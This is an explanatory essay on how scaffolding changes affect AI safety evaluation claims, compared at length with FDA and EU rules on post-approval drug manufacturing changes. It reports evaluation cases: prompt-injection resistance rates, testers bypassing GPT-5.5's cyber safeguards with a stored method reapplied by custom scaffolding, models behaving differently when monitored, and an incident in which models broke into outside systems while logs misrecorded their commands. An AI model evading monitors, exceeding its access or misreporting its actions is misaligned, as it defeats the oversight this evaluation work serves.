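# When safety evaluations of an AI model still hold after its scaffolding changes

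## What an evaluation result covers: the model, its scaffolding and the claim

Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories run safety evaluations on AI models to learn what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. A language model by itself only turns text into text. To test it on a multi-step task, an evaluator has to add instructions, tools and control software, which together are called scaffolding, or a "harness". Developers can rebuild the scaffolding without retraining the model, and often do so after the evaluation. The results then describe a different system from the one in use, and someone has to decide which results still hold.

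A developer might test a model as a chatbot and then release it with a web browser and a tool for running code. OpenAI faced nearly this situation in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined a new model from the same family as its earlier o3 with a visual browser, a terminal for running code and connections to outside data such as Google Drive. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), covers several kinds of test, and the new tools affected them very differently.

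Tests of whether the model refuses requests for hateful or illegal content still made sense for ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI ran them again. ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on the standard set and generally better on a harder one. The older figures on hallucination (false answers to factual questions) were not comparable, because OpenAI had measured o3 without browsing and ChatGPT agent can always browse. OpenAI measured o3 again with browsing on and got better figures. Results from a chatbot without a browser are of little use for judging prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other material the model will read, because such a chatbot opens no web pages. In new tests, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of a set of visual-browser cases, but resisted only 67% of the attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive data. Browsing also made the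 capability tests harder to interpret, since a model that can look up an answer may score well without being able to work it out. Only the comparison of o3 with and without browsing isolates the effect of the scaffolding, because ChatGPT agent was also a newly trained model.

### The parts of scaffolding

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe a model at work in its scaffolding as a loop. At step *t* the system is in a state *s*ₜ, which holds everything that has accumulated so far, including any stored memory. The model never sees *s*ₜ directly. It sees *c*(*s*ₜ), the selection that the scaffolding makes from the state, and it draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on that selection:

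*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*(*s*ₜ))

Here π is the model. The scaffolding carries out the action, receives an observation from the environment, filters or checks it, and builds the next state from the result. Changing the scaffolding does not change π, but it can change the selection *c*, which actions have any effect, how the scaffolding builds the next state, or when the loop stops.

Each part of the scaffolding affects one or more of these. The scaffolding puts the system prompt before the user's words, so the model reads the rules and aims in it first. The tool list determines which actions the model can take, and the model learns from the tool descriptions what each tool is for and how to call it. The control loop calls the model, runs the action it chose, returns the outcome, and then retries, continues or stops. This determines how many chances the model gets to notice and repair a mistake. Memory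 carries notes and findings from one step or session to the next. Context compaction shortens a long record so that what matters for the task still fits into the text the model can read at once. Sub-agents are additional model instances that do parts of the job. The orchestration divides the work, combines the results and determines what each sub-agent sees. A token budget limits how much text the model may process (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and therefore how long it can keep trying. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs and can block a request or an answer.

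Researchers divide scaffolding into different numbers of parts. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) list six in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Zhang and colleagues list seven, and Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) list eight in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. The number matters little, but one of Gertler and colleagues' criteria for listing a part separately is useful: it must be able to fail separately from the rest. For instance, a sandbox sets hard limits on which files and networks a program can reach, while permission rules determine which actions within those limits need a person's approval. A program can delete files it had no authority to delete without leaving its sandbox. Anyone who records both parts under "security" won't be able to tell later which one changed.

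A configuration is one exact combination of model version, scaffolding, budget and safeguards. Every evaluation result comes from testing a particular configuration, even if the report names only the model.

### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

"Safety evaluation" can mean almost any test that bears on risk. Three kinds of these tests depend on scaffolding in different ways.

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it is set up to do its best. Drawing out this performance is called elicitation, and it may involve better prompts, more tools, further training or a larger budget. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body for AI developers, places these tests before the developer adds guardrails, because they are meant to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability.

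Safeguard tests, run after the guardrails are in place, check whether filters, monitors and trained refusals withstand someone trying to defeat them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating these tests whenever the developer adds a tool or builds the model into a broader system, since scaffolding changes can invalidate the earlier results.

In the narrow sense, a safety evaluation tests how a system tends to behave, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or cheats on its tasks. Many researchers call this tendency "propensity". The post *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the word for what models will try to do, as opposed to what they are capable of. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares models' general capability ratings with their safety scores and reports a correlation of only about 0.10, so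 a capability result is a poor guide to tendencies.

UK AISI measures a model's tendencies by changing its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes. If a model deletes important messages less often once it learns that people are monitoring it, its choice probably depends on whether anyone would notice. The institute varied 12 such factors across 11 test environments, in more than 600,000 evaluations. A system prompt, an approval rule or a visible log is also part of a model's situation, so a developer who changes one for commercial reasons may be altering a factor that such an experiment would vary on purpose.

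### The scaffolding that each claim requires

The right scaffolding for a test depends on the conclusion the result is meant to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), which advises outside evaluators, distinguishes three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Scaffolding it requires | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest elicited capability: the system can do tasks of a given type when set up to do its best | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, scaffolding, elicitation, budget and cost, and why this set-up is a fair stand-in for the capability |
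| Controlled comparison: system A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffolding or a fixed set selected in advance | Everything the systems shared, the cost, and the known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand attack | The strongest credible attack for a stated type of adversary, including any scaffolding that adversary would build | The safeguards in force, the attack strategy, the scaffolding that carried it out, and the budget |

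For the first claim, a weak set-up causes measurement error. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on simulated computer networks when the scaffolding compacted its context during long runs. A tester who left out compaction would have understated the model's capability. A small token budget can have the same effect. On a similar UK AISI test, performance rose by up to 59% when the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it was still rising at the highest budget. In such cases, OpenAI advises calling the score a lower bound.

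A controlled comparison can use a set-up that draws less than the best performance from every system, provided the set-up stays the same. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimates how long a task (in human working time) each model can complete. When it enlarged its task set and moved to different evaluation software, it announced the change and evaluated models again with the new set-up. However, a shared set-up may still suit one developer's models better than another's because, as Gertler and colleagues point out, developers train models to work with particular scaffolding. OpenAI, for example, proposes its own coding tool, Codex CLI, as one possible shared scaffolding.

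When an evaluation tests safeguards, the attacker's scaffolding may matter most. In UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, expert testers found a method that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build custom scaffolding that stored the method and reapplied it at every turn. A test with hand-typed prompts would have supported a much narrower claim about resistance to simple prompting.

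The table has no row for tendencies. OpenAI states in a footnote that it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment or propensity, and that scaffolding built for longer tasks may also change which unintended behaviours evaluators need to look for. This is a serious gap, because an evaluator measuring a capability can aim for the maximum, but it is unclear what to aim for when measuring a tendency. One option is to test with the actual product's scaffolding. The choice could matter a great deal, since Gertler and colleagues relay a preliminary OpenAI finding that one harmful tendency can fall more than 100-fold when production scaffolding and a production system prompt replace the research set-up. That figure comes from a single evaluation, but it shows that a measured tendency may depend much more on the configuration than on the model.

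### How one change can spoil one claim and spare another

Zhang and colleagues write *B*(*M*, *H*) for the score of model *M* under scaffolding *H*, which makes it easier to see how a change in scaffolding affects each claim. The claim that a model cannot do X means that *B*(*M*, *H*) stays below some threshold for every credible *H*, so one credible *H* that reaches the threshold refutes it. The claim that the model can do X requires only one *H* under which it succeeds. Later scaffolding cannot undo that result, although a product that drops a necessary tool may lose the ability. A ranking under a fixed scaffolding *H*\* has the form *B*(*M*₁, *H*\*) > *B*(*M*₂, *H*\*). Because this claim specifies its scaffolding, changes to other scaffolding cannot make it false.

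Evaluators might give two models a plain terminal and ask them to break into a test network. Neither succeeds, but the first gets further than the second. If a much better tool for analysing networks appears some months later, the finding that these models cannot break in is obsolete until somebody tests them with the new tool. The ranking of the two models on the plain terminal still holds.

Changing the scaffolding can change how models rank. In an experiment with three models, three scaffoldings and 100 coding tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffoldings, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. That count calls for some caution, because three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one solved task in 200 attempts. Even so, a buyer who will use the new tool cannot rely on the old ranking.

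Safeguard claims can fail when the other claims still hold. If a developer removes an output filter, the earlier safeguard test no longer describes the product, but an estimate of maximum capability made without the filter is unaffected. Adding a tool can give attackers a route that the old test never covered, because the tool's output enters the text that the model reads and may carry their instructions. An existing tool can create the same problem, as in the "rug-pull" attack that Gertler and colleagues describe, where a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted.

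### What a result must record

These judgements are possible only if the original evaluators recorded what they tested. OpenAI says a report should include the claim, the content of the evaluation, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. Two proposals from 2026 give more detailed requirements for reporting the scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a "Harness Card" with minimum entries for seven layers, and Gertler and colleagues set out mandatory fields for their eight components.

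An evaluation result also needs a record of how it was scored. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reports the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score. When they graded the same stored outputs under different rules, scores moved by as much as 20.9 percentage points, so two scores can differ even when the model and scaffolding are identical. The researchers therefore ask others to publish the runs themselves along with the scoring rule, which also allows the runs to be reanalysed to answer new questions. In the published runs of GAP, a tool-safety study, they found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe had made forbidden tool calls.

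Taken together, the proposals come to roughly the following record.

| Entry | Detail to record | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and tasks | The claim under test, and enough about the tasks to see what they measure | OpenAI |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting, for each role if several models take part | OpenAI; Gertler and colleagues |
| Standing instructions | Each source of instructions, and when and in what order it loads | Gertler and colleagues |
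| Tools | Tools switched on, the version of their descriptions, the form of error messages | Gertler and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Control loop and sub-agents | Rules for delegating, retrying and stopping | Gertler and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Context and memory | Context limit, compaction, retrieval, and what persists between sessions | Gertler and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
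| Limits on action | Sandbox, network access, and actions that need a person's approval | Gertler and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitors and blocking systems in force | OpenAI |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | OpenAI |
| Scoring | The rule that turns runs into a score, and the number of runs that failed or dropped out | Masters and colleagues |
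| Validity checks | How evaluators looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance | OpenAI |

A single description at release may not be enough, because users can change settings and some agents now edit their own tools and instructions while they work. Gertler and colleagues ask for five records: what the developer ships, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, the material changes during it, and the configuration and outcome at the end. Using public documentation, they filled in their own form for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and found that the product does not produce any of the records for individual runs, though its logs allow them to be partly reconstructed.

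One obstacle to such records is that vendors may regard their scaffolding as a trade secret. Gertler and colleagues suggest keeping source code and private prompts out of the public version while still letting authorised reviewers inspect them. A second obstacle, which is harder to remove, is that an agent that can switch off an approval rule may also be able to leave that change out of the log. After an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI models under evaluation broke into outside systems, independent investigators found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, at least one recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. The discrepancies were small, but they are a good reason to keep the log where the agent cannot write to it and to check it against independent observation.

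Even a perfect record can show only whether the configuration has changed. Gertler and colleagues count a change as "material" if it alters any of the eight components, the choice of model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. By that standard, a reworded tool description and a new web browser are both material, though they clearly need different amounts of new testing. Drug regulators make the same kind of decision when a manufacturer changes the formulation or production of an approved medicine and they must judge whether the earlier evidence still covers the new version. They have long sorted such changes by the evidence each one requires, but AI developers have no settled equivalent.

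## How drug regulators decide which changes need new evidence

A drug company wins approval for a medicine by testing batches made from one recipe, on particular machines, in a particular factory. It may later change all of these, for example when a supplier drops an ingredient or sales outgrow the equipment. Repeating the clinical trials after each change would be expensive and usually uninformative. But some changes do matter. For example, a tablet pressed from a different powder can contain the right dose but release it too slowly.

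The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides separately how a company must report a change and how much evidence the company needs to support it. Federal regulations set the reporting rules, while the evidence needed is mostly described in guidance documents that FDA wrote in the 1990s. Riskier changes generally require stricter reporting and more evidence, but one can increase without the other.

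### How a company reports a change

The company itself classifies the change under section 314.70 of the federal drug regulations, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. (An NDA is a new drug application, the file on which FDA bases its approval.) The classification depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that may affect safety or effectiveness.

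If a manufacturing change has substantial potential for harm, the company must submit a supplement to its application and wait for FDA's approval before selling the changed product. If the potential is moderate, the company must submit a supplement and may start selling 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA replies within that time that the change needs approval or that information is missing. For some moderate changes, sales may begin as soon as FDA receives the supplement. If the potential is minimal, the company reports the change in its next annual report. The company must assess the effects of every manufacturing change before distributing the product, including changes it reports only in the annual report.

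Most changes to a drug's formula need approval in advance, but a company can remove an ingredient that only colours the tablet, or replace a machine with another of the same design, and just report the change in its annual report. The direction of a change also matters. A company may strengthen a warning on the label without waiting for approval, but it generally needs approval to weaken one. FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004), which classifies many kinds of change, likewise treats tightening a quality criterion as minor and most relaxations as major.

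Good test results do not necessarily make a change minor. FDA notes that some changes carry a substantial potential for harm even if the product still passes its approved quality tests. Changes to sterilisation are an example, because a company can test only a few vials from a batch and patients will receive the others. FDA also recommends that a company seek prior approval for any change that its own assessment shows has harmed the product, whatever category the change would otherwise fall into.

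### How much evidence a changed tablet needs

FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (1995), known as SUPAC-IR, covers the evidence needed when a company changes an approved tablet or capsule that releases its drug soon after the patient swallows it. Its rules on composition apply only to the inactive ingredients. The active drug stays the same while the company changes what surrounds it, much as a developer changes the scaffolding around an unchanged model.

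The FDA sorts composition changes into three levels. Level 1 changes are "unlikely to have any detectable impact" on the quality and performance of the formulation. For these changes, the company runs the tests that every batch has to pass, puts one batch into long-term storage to check that it keeps, and describes the change in its annual report.

Level 2 changes could have a significant impact. For these, the company adds three months of data from accelerated storage tests and, in most cases, new dissolution tests, which measure how fast the tablet releases its drug in liquid. Level 3 changes are likely to have a significant impact and require a bioequivalence study, in which volunteers take both versions of the tablet and researchers compare the drug levels in their blood. The company can skip this study if it has already verified that its laboratory results predict what happens in the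 body. Composition changes at both levels need FDA's approval in advance, so the levels differ in the evidence they require but not in how the company reports the change.

FDA mostly uses arithmetic to decide a change's level. It sets a limit on the change in each type of ingredient, in percentage points of the tablet's total weight, and a cap on the sum of all the changes.

| Ingredient | Level 1, up to | Level 2, up to |
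|---|---|---|
| Filler (adds bulk) | ±5 | ±10 |
| Disintegrant (makes the tablet break up), starch | ±3 | ±6 |
| Disintegrant, other | ±1 | ±2 |
| Binder (holds the powder together) | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| Lubricant (stops the powder sticking to the press), calcium or magnesium stearate | ±0.25 | ±0.5 |
| Lubricant, other | ±1 | ±2 |
| Glidant (helps the powder flow), talc | ±1 | ±2 |
| Glidant, other | ±0.1 | ±0.2 |
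| Film coat | ±1 | ±2 |
| Sum of all changes | 5 | 10 |

Magnesium stearate repels water and can slow a tablet's dissolution, which probably explains why its limit is one-twentieth of the filler's. FDA gives no derivation for the individual limits. It credits a workshop with industry scientists and research at several universities, including work at the University of Maryland on how manufacturing affects such products. Each Level 2 limit is double the Level 1 limit, so the exact limits must be partly a matter of convention.

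The FDA classifies some changes by type rather than by percentage. Switching to a different technical grade of the same ingredient is a Level 2 change, and adding a new ingredient is normally Level 3. FDA's *SUPAC-IR Questions and Answers about SUPAC-IR Guidance* (1997) also puts a change of granulating solvent, such as from alcohol to water, in Level 3, even though the solvent may be gone from the finished tablet. A new supplier for an ingredient of the same grade and specifications needs only a mention in the annual report.

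### A worked example

Suppose a company makes a 400 mg tablet containing 100 mg of drug, 180 mg of lactose and 92 mg of microcrystalline cellulose (both fillers), 16 mg of disintegrant, 8 mg of binder and 4 mg of magnesium stearate (the lubricant). 1% of the tablet's weight is 4 mg. The company wants more lubricant because the powder is sticking to the press, and it adjusts the fillers to keep the total at 400 mg.

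| New version | Changes, in percentage points | Sum | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stearate 5 mg, lactose 179 mg | +0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Everything is within the Level 1 limits |
| Stearate 6 mg, lactose 178 mg | +0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | Stearate has moved by more than 0.25 |
| Stearate 7 mg, lactose 177 mg | +0.75, −0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | Stearate has moved by more than 0.5 |
| Stearate 5 mg, lactose 168 mg, cellulose 103 mg | +0.25, −3, +2.75 | 6.0 | 2 | Each ingredient is within its Level 1 limit, but the sum is over 5 |

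Increases and decreases both add to the total. In FDA's example, raising lactose by 2.5 percentage points and lowering cellulose by 2.5 points gives a total change of 5 points, the most that Level 1 allows.

FDA measures every change from the approved target composition, not from the latest version. If the company raised stearate from 4 mg to 5 mg this year and to 6 mg the next, each step would add only 1 mg, a Level 1 change on its own, but the second would count as a move from 4 mg to 6 mg, which is Level 2. FDA confirmed in 1997 that Level 1 and Level 2 changes do not alter the original target, so a formula cannot drift far from the tested one without triggering stricter requirements.

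If an ingredient serves more than one function, the company should apply the tightest of the relevant limits. For example, if starch serves as filler, disintegrant and binder in the same tablet, the company could change it by only 0.5 points within Level 1, compared with 5 points if it were purely a filler.

### Why the drug itself matters

How much testing the 6 mg version needs depends on the drug. A swallowed drug has to dissolve in the gut and then pass through the gut wall, and FDA classes drugs as high or low in solubility and permeability. A drug is highly soluble if the largest dose on sale dissolves in 250 ml of liquid or less at the pH between 1 and 8 where it dissolves least. If 1 mg dissolves in each millilitre at that pH, a 100 mg dose needs 100 ml and the drug counts as highly soluble. If the company also sold a 400 mg dose, that dose would need 400 ml and the same drug would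 count as poorly soluble. A drug is generally highly permeable if the body absorbs more than 90% of it.

If the drug dissolves well and crosses the gut wall easily, the 6 mg version only has to release 85% of it within 15 minutes in dilute acid. If the tablet fails, the company must run fuller tests. If the drug dissolves well but crosses the gut wall poorly, the company measures release at several points over up to two hours and shows that the old and new tablets have similar curves. If the drug crosses the wall well but dissolves poorly, the company makes this comparison in five liquids, from strong acid to slightly alkaline, because the speed of release may limit how much of the drug reaches the blood.

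If the drug is poor in both respects, the 6 mg version moves up to Level 3 and the company needs a study in people. The same is true if the drug has a narrow therapeutic range, meaning that an effective dose is close to a harmful one. FDA's list of these drugs includes warfarin, lithium and phenytoin. Even a small change in their absorption could leave a patient untreated or poisoned.

If a company does not know how permeable its drug is, FDA advises it to assume that permeability is low and test accordingly. The extra testing gives companies a reason to study their drugs more closely before changing the tablets.

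### Changes of site, batch size, equipment and process

SUPAC-IR has a separate set of levels for each type of manufacturing change, and the same level number can call for different evidence in different sets. For example, a Level 3 change of site needs no study in people, while a Level 3 change of process does. FDA's 2004 guidance overrides SUPAC's 1995 reporting routes wherever the two conflict, except for changes in composition. It leaves recommendations on evidence to other guidance, including SUPAC. For an ordinary tablet, the two documents together give roughly the following.

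| Change | Main new evidence | Reporting in 1995 | Reporting since 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move within one facility | None beyond routine batch tests | Annual report | Usually none |
| Move to an adjacent building | One batch in long-term storage | Supplement, no prior approval | None if both buildings count as the same site |
| Move to a different campus | Dissolution curves in one liquid; accelerated storage | Supplement, no prior approval | Supplement with 30-day wait; prior approval if the site lacks a satisfactory inspection |
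| Batch up to 10 times the test batch | One batch in long-term storage | Annual report | Annual report |
| Batch more than 10 times the test batch | Dissolution curves in one liquid; accelerated storage | Supplement, no prior approval | Annual report |
| Equipment of the same design and operating principle | One batch in long-term storage | Annual report | Annual report |
| Equipment of a different design and principle | Dissolution curves in five liquids; accelerated storage | Prior approval | Supplement with 30-day wait, unless it changes the process fundamentally |
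| Mixing times or speeds outside the validated range | Dissolution curves in one liquid | Supplement, no prior approval | Supplement with 30-day wait |
| New type of process, such as pressing dry powder instead of first making wet granules | Dissolution curves and a study in people | Prior approval | Prior approval |

A change can need new evidence even when it doesn't need a separate submission to FDA. When a company scales up a batch more than tenfold, FDA still recommends comparing the dissolution of the old and new tablets, but the company can now put the results in its annual report instead of sending a separate supplement.

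These levels depend on the company changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. SUPAC-IR covers a change of site only if the new factory uses the same equipment, written procedures and environmental conditions, including temperature and humidity ranges. If the procedures differ, FDA infers that the process has changed as well, and the company needs prior approval. This condition makes the scheme workable because the company then knows which evidence it can carry over and which part of production it has to examine.

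Poor records can also put a small change in a stricter category. Adjusting a mixing time within a range the company has already validated is a Level 1 change, the mildest kind of process change. Without a validated range, the same adjustment no longer qualifies as Level 1. If the application never specified the mixing speed, a company that wants to change it should seek prior approval, because FDA has no recorded speed to compare with the new one.

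### Several changes at once

Changes often come in groups. A company that moves to a new factory may also buy new machines and alter its process to suit them. In its 2004 guidance, FDA recommends that the company report related changes together, under the strictest category that applies to any of them. If the new site needs a 30-day wait and the new process needs prior approval, the whole package needs prior approval.

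The strictest-category rule prevents a company from hiding a major change among minor ones, but it does not account for several small changes adding up to a large effect. Two changes that each require only an annual report still require only an annual report when made together, even if both slow the tablet's dissolution. The cap on summed changes addresses this problem for ingredient weights, but no similar cap covers, say, a little more lubricant combined with a longer mixing time.

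SUPAC-IR leaves combinations of changes to case-by-case judgement. Companies that make several changes at once, or "over a short period of time", should contact FDA or look for other guidance. When companies asked how long a short period is, FDA declined to give a figure. It also said it would not generally request a study in people just because a company had made many changes that did not individually need one. This is the weakest part of the system, and it relies on reviewers noticing interactions between changes that the categories do not capture.

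### Established conditions

Long lists of change types also take little account of what an individual company knows about its own process. One company may have shown that mixing speed makes no difference to its tablets, while another has never checked. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies from around the world, addressed this in its Q12 guideline. The US edition is FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021).

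Q12 divides the manufacturing information in a drug application into established conditions and supportive information. Established conditions are the legally binding details needed to assure the product's quality, and a company must tell the regulator if it changes one. Supportive information helps the regulator understand the product, and the company may change what it describes without telling the regulator. The company must still manage and document every change in its own quality system, where inspectors may check it.

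The company identifies the established conditions of a process by first assessing how strongly each setting could affect the product. It considers how severe the harm could be and whether its experiments covered the variation expected in normal production. ICH counts a setting as an established condition if it is critical or if the company cannot reasonably exclude an effect on quality. The company then separately assesses the risk of changing each established condition, which determines whether it must seek approval for a change or only notify the regulator. The regulator reviews the proposed list and the reporting categories.

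The length of the list depends on how well the company understands its process. A company that knows little has to list many settings and material properties, because it cannot show which ones are harmless. With more research, it can focus on the few that matter most. A company that measures the product continuously during manufacture may commit mainly to results. For instance, it could promise that the powder will be evenly mixed, and vary the mixing time until the instruments show that it is. FDA requires companies that take this approach to monitor every property that could affect quality.

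Listing established conditions is optional unless a regulation requires it, and the company should revise the list as it learns more. Q12 also has a procedure for agreeing on a plan for a future change before making it. For an AI developer, the most useful idea may be that the burden of proof is on the company, which must have grounds for excluding an effect before it treats a setting as free to change. It is not enough that nobody has seen the setting cause trouble.

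### The European categories

The European Union sorts changes, which it calls variations, in much the same way. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1234/2008* (European Commission, 2008, as amended up to January 2025) defines a Type IA variation as one with minimal or no impact on quality, safety or efficacy. The company makes the change and normally reports it within 12 months, although some Type IA variations require immediate notice. A Type II variation may have a significant impact and needs approval, with a standard assessment period of 60 days. For Type IB variations, which fall between the two, the company notifies the authority and can treat the change as accepted if it receives no unfavourable opinion within 30 days of the authority acknowledging a valid notification.

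The European Medicines Agency's *New variations guidelines to streamline lifecycle management of medicines* lists a new company address as an example of a Type IA change, an agreed safety update as a Type IB change, and a new medical use as a Type II change. The annexes to ICH Q12 give a rough mapping between the US and European systems.

| ICH term | US route | EU type |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Supplement with approval before sale | Type II |
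| Notification, moderate risk | Supplement with 30-day wait | Type IB |
| Notification, low risk | Supplement with sale on receipt, or annual report | Type IA |

Under the European rules, a variation that fits no listed category is Type IB by default. The company can request Type II treatment instead, and the authority can impose it after concluding that the variation may have a significant impact. A company unsure how to classify a variation can ask beforehand for a recommendation, which the authority has 60 days to deliver. These recommendations are then incorporated into the published guidelines, so the next company to make the same change can find it listed. When a company submits several variations together, the strictest procedure among them applies, as in the United States.

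The European Commission's new guidelines on the categories took effect on 15 January 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *The Guidelines on the revised Variations Framework are applicable* (2026) reports that several changes moved down from Type II to Type IB or from Type IB to Type IA. A change qualifies for the lower category, which has lighter reporting requirements, only if the company shows that it meets every listed condition. Otherwise, the change stays in the higher category. The conditions have also become more detailed.

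### The reasoning behind the levels

In its guidance on changes for the annual report, FDA describes grading changes into levels by risk as a way to make better use of limited regulatory resources. Reviewers who spend less time on printing inks have more time for sterile injections. A regulator also needs a way to decide which level each change belongs in.

For tablets, FDA can follow a known chain of causes: the tablet breaks up, the drug dissolves, it crosses the gut wall, and it reaches the blood. A change in lubricant mainly affects how the drug dissolves, so the company measures dissolution. The drug's solubility and permeability indicate how likely a change in dissolution is to affect the patient, and its therapeutic range indicates how much harm that would do. A dissolution test can replace a study in people only because scientists understand how the two are connected. When a change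 goes beyond what they can predict from laboratory tests, FDA asks for a study in people.

FDA also asks for less when there is relevant experience to rely on. If a company has sold a new drug for about five years, or a new dosage form for about three, FDA expects there to be enough stability data that some tests that might otherwise require three batches require only one. A packaging material can qualify for an annual report if FDA has already reviewed it in an approved product of the same kind, but not if it is unfamiliar. If a company cannot confirm such a precedent, FDA's 2004 guidance lets it create one by reporting the change for a single product in the higher category, then using the lower category for its other products.

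The percentages in SUPAC-IR are therefore of little use without the pharmacology behind them. Evaluators could easily copy the three levels for AI scaffolding, but it would be difficult to find an equivalent of solubility, a property that they can measure with little effort and that predicts which changes will affect the result.

### FDA's 2026 consultation

FDA is now asking whether its levels are out of date. On 3 March 2026 it published *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026), which requests comments within 90 days on SUPAC-IR and its companion documents for other types of medicine. FDA had finished all of these guidances between 1995 and 1997, apart from an equipment addendum that it updated in 2014.

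The agency gives two main reasons for the review. Methods of assessing risk have improved, so companies can now identify and control the effects of a change better than they could in the 1990s. Newer guidance, including Q12, also supersedes some of the SUPAC recommendations and may conflict with others. FDA still considers the principle of matching the burden to the risk relevant. It credits the guidances with reducing the number of changes that need approval, saving companies money and letting its reviewers focus on the riskiest changes.

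FDA asks which sections companies still use, which it should delete, and whether it should merge the documents into one. It also asks how to fit the old levels together with established conditions and with plans that regulators approve in advance, and whether a company can readily tell the type and level of a change from the text alone. There is good reason to doubt that a company can, because one that makes a much larger batch of tablets today has to look up the required evidence in a 1995 document and the reporting route in a 2004 document that contradicts it.

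## How a changed medicine is shown to match the old one, and where that failed

The tests that can show whether a changed medicine still matches the old one differ in how long they take and how many people they need. A dissolution test takes an afternoon, and a bioequivalence study in a few dozen healthy volunteers takes weeks. A trial in patients can show whether people get better or come to harm, but it may need hundreds of patients and several years.

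Each cheap test is a surrogate, or stand-in, for a more expensive one. Researchers can rely on it only if they know it predicts the result they care about, and it may predict one kind of harm but miss another. For example, a drug can provoke the immune system at a normal blood level, so comparing blood levels won't reveal the reaction.

### Comparing dissolution curves

To compare the dissolution of an old and a new tablet, technicians sample the liquid at set times and record the percentage of the drug released so far. They often summarise the comparison with a similarity factor, *f*₂. If *R*ₜ is the percentage that the old product has released at time *t*, *T*ₜ is the percentage for the new one, and *n* is the number of sampling times, then

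*f*₂ = 50 × log₁₀ { 100 ÷ √[ 1 + (1/*n*) Σ (*R*ₜ − *T*ₜ)² ] }

If the curves are identical, every difference is zero and *f*₂ is 50 × log₁₀ 100, or 100. FDA treats a value from 50 to 100 as showing similarity (Silva, Davies and Löbenberg, 2018, *Are Excipients Inert?*). If the new tablet is 10 percentage points behind at every sampling time, the average squared difference is 100 and *f*₂ is 50 × log₁₀ (100 ÷ √101), or 49.9, so the pass mark of 50 corresponds to a constant gap of about 10 points.

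| Constant gap between the curves, in percentage points | *f*₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 83 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 15 | 41 |
| 20 | 35 |

The formula squares the differences, so a tablet that is 10 points too fast scores the same as one that is 10 points too slow. It then averages them, so a 20-point gap at one of four sampling times and none at the other three also gives 49.9. It compares average curves, so it does not show whether some tablets in a batch release their drug much faster than others. Linking a 10-point difference to harm in patients requires knowledge of the drug, which the formula does not include.

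### Comparing blood levels

In a typical bioequivalence study, each volunteer takes both versions on separate occasions, with enough time between them for the first dose to clear. Researchers measure the drug's peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time. For each measure, they calculate the average ratio of new to old and a 90% confidence interval, which is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The whole interval must usually lie between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.8, so the rule would give the same result if they divided old by new instead.

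The usual way to compare two groups, looking for a statistically significant difference, is a poor way to show that two medicines match, because a small or careless study is likely to miss a real difference. A company could improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer volunteers. The bioequivalence rule removes this advantage, as two hypothetical studies show.

| Study | Average ratio | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Bioequivalent? |
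|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95% | 70% to 129% | No | No |
| Large | 92% | 88% to 96% | Yes | Yes |

The small study found no difference, but its data are compatible with patients getting 30% less of the drug. The large study did find a difference and showed that it is small enough to accept. If the true ratio is exactly on one of the limits, the new version has at most a 5% chance of passing. (Evaluators can use the same kind of equivalence test on AI systems.)

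Real studies can come close to the limits. *A comparison of the bioequivalence of two formulations of epoetin alfa* describes tests of an injected hormone with and without gelatin. At the lowest dose, the interval for peak concentration ran from 0.906 to 1.24, barely inside the upper limit. The researchers could not determine the ratio for total exposure at that dose because 12 of 60 values were negative after they subtracted the hormone already in the volunteers' blood.

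### When the product is a protein

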